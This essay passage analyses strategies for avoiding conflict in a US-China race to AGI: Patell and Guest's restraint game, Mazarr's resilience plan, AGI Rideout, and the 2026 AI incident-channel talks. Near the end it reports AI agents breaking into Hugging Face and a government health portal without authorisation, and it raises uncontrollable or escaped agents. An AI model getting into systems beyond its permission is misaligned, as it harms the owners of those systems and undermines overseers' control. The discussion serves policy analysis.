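Another suggestion was for developers to sign a contract now, agreeing that whoever builds the first AGI may ask the others to stop and must treat them well in return. The leader would then have to deal only with the few who refused to sign. This has the usual commitment problem, since nobody could make the winner keep its promise. It would also work badly in a close race, because two companies a few weeks apart could easily disagree about which had come first.

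### Demonstrating restraint

A leader can also try to make its rivals less afraid of it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"). They mainly want to avoid a preventive war against the United States, but they also note that frightened governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep up, so reassurance could reduce the danger of an accident too.

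The difficulty is the commitment problem again, since the promise has to hold after the leader has become much more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Even large sums that the leader had staked on its good behaviour might become trivial if AI made it enormously rich. The people in charge may also be replaced, or may themselves change once great power is within reach.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show which promises could work. State A is going to get a decisive strategic advantage, and State B doesn't know whether A is restrained or aggressive. B decides whether to attack before A gets its advantage. If B waits, A decides whether to trample B, which would be worth *V* to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

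Suppose A has arranged to incur a penalty *m* if it tramples B. If *m* is at least as large as *V*, even an aggressive A gains nothing by trampling B. B can then safely leave A alone without knowing whether A is aggressive.

A sacrifice doesn't have this effect if A makes it in advance, regardless of how it behaves later. Once A has its advantage, the money is gone whether or not it tramples its rivals, so trampling is as attractive as before. An aggressive A also has more to gain than a restrained A from avoiding an early attack, so it is at least as willing to pay for a show of goodwill. Rivals should therefore judge the leader's promise by what it would lose by breaking it, rather than by how much it spent on making it.

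A penalty that restrains A now may fail later if A becomes more aggressive. Let *p* be the chance of that failure, *c* B's loss from a preventive war, and *T* its loss if A trampled it. B should wait only if *pT* is no greater than *c*. If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it can tolerate at most a 20% chance that the penalty will fail.

In this model, A is certain to get a decisive advantage, which is the hardest case for reassurance. If B thinks A has only a 10% chance of getting one, B's expected loss is at most 10, and it shouldn't attack even if it is sure that A is aggressive. Patell and Guest likewise expect restraint to work much better when rivals are uncertain about the leader's abilities and aims, or think that its advantage would be temporary. So a leader with a small lead doesn't need to do as much to reassure its rivals, provided it starts before its lead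 grows.

The measures they think the United States could begin soon are modest. Its AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and insist on being consulted before any first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-run attack on a rival's computing centres, which could take only hours and involve no soldiers.

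Their bolder ideas would back the promise with real penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or fit its military data centres with a switch that cuts the power if it strikes first. Each idea has obvious weaknesses, since a powerful aggressor might take the chips back by force, deceive the sensors or secretly build weapons without the restrictions. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today.

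An AI company can't reassure Beijing on its own. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program had beaten the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. A promise from the American government would also reassure Beijing much less if an American company remained free to attack.

Demonstrating restraint has a more basic drawback for people who fear extinction, because a leader that credibly gives up the power to attack can't also keep an attack in reserve against an unsafe project. Restraint may help if a rival is rushing out of fear, but it won't make a rival careful if that rival is greedy or thinks the danger is imaginary.

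### Mutual restraint and riding out the transition

Mazarr proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He doesn't expect the promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. These promises would be a starting point for further measures, perhaps including cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

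His proposal centres on resilience. The United States would spread out and harden its AI infrastructure, build spare capacity and preserve its ability to retaliate, so that no rival could hope to get away with an attack. It would also protect its power grids, water supplies and other critical systems, keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and learn as much as possible about Chinese progress. He thinks this copies what really kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither side could disarm the other.

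All this depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers anyone complete domination. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view. If the first mover's advantage is enormous, the stalemate becomes a race, and each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. Both might understand the risk of ruin and still fear each other more. China has remained several months behind for years, which so far fits Mazarr's expectation better, but this can't show what will happen once AI does most AI research.

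Resilience may also have drawbacks. Scattering and hardening data centres would protect careless projects as well as careful ones, making them all harder to shut down in an emergency. Mazarr suggests hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, which could make it harder for rivals to reassure each other. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may need to track large amounts of computing power to be sure there are no secret data centres. If both countries keep investing heavily to avoid falling behind, both may also reach the dangerous systems sooner.

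Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar strategy called AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military uses of AI by its adversaries. They say the aim is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race takes and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow it. But nobody could ride out an AI that killed everyone, so in the earlier example the strategy might keep a crisis from making matters worse but would leave most of the 50% in place.

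### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

The American and Chinese governments took some first steps towards managing the danger together in 2026. Little had followed from a 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the May summit in Beijing, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24. The White House had recently accused Chinese organisations of stealing American technology on an industrial scale.

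The two presidents met again in Washington in September. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent named uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible subjects. The Chinese foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. The White House gave no date for opening the channel and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and how much each side would have to disclose.

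In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other.

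Such an incident could look just like the covert sabotage a narrow leader might attempt. A warning through the channel might keep a real accident from starting a war. But a government that had sabotaged its rival could use the channel to claim that one of its agents had escaped, so the warnings will help only if each side can check them.

On 10 November Bessent said that work to set up the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This part of the plan matters most to somebody who fears a careless rival, because better testing could make the rival's AI safer without anyone attacking it. But sharing methods would not oblige either country to use them, or to hold back a model that failed.

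The announcements included no limit on AI development, no inspections and no promise to leave the other side's projects alone. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the presidents planned to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.
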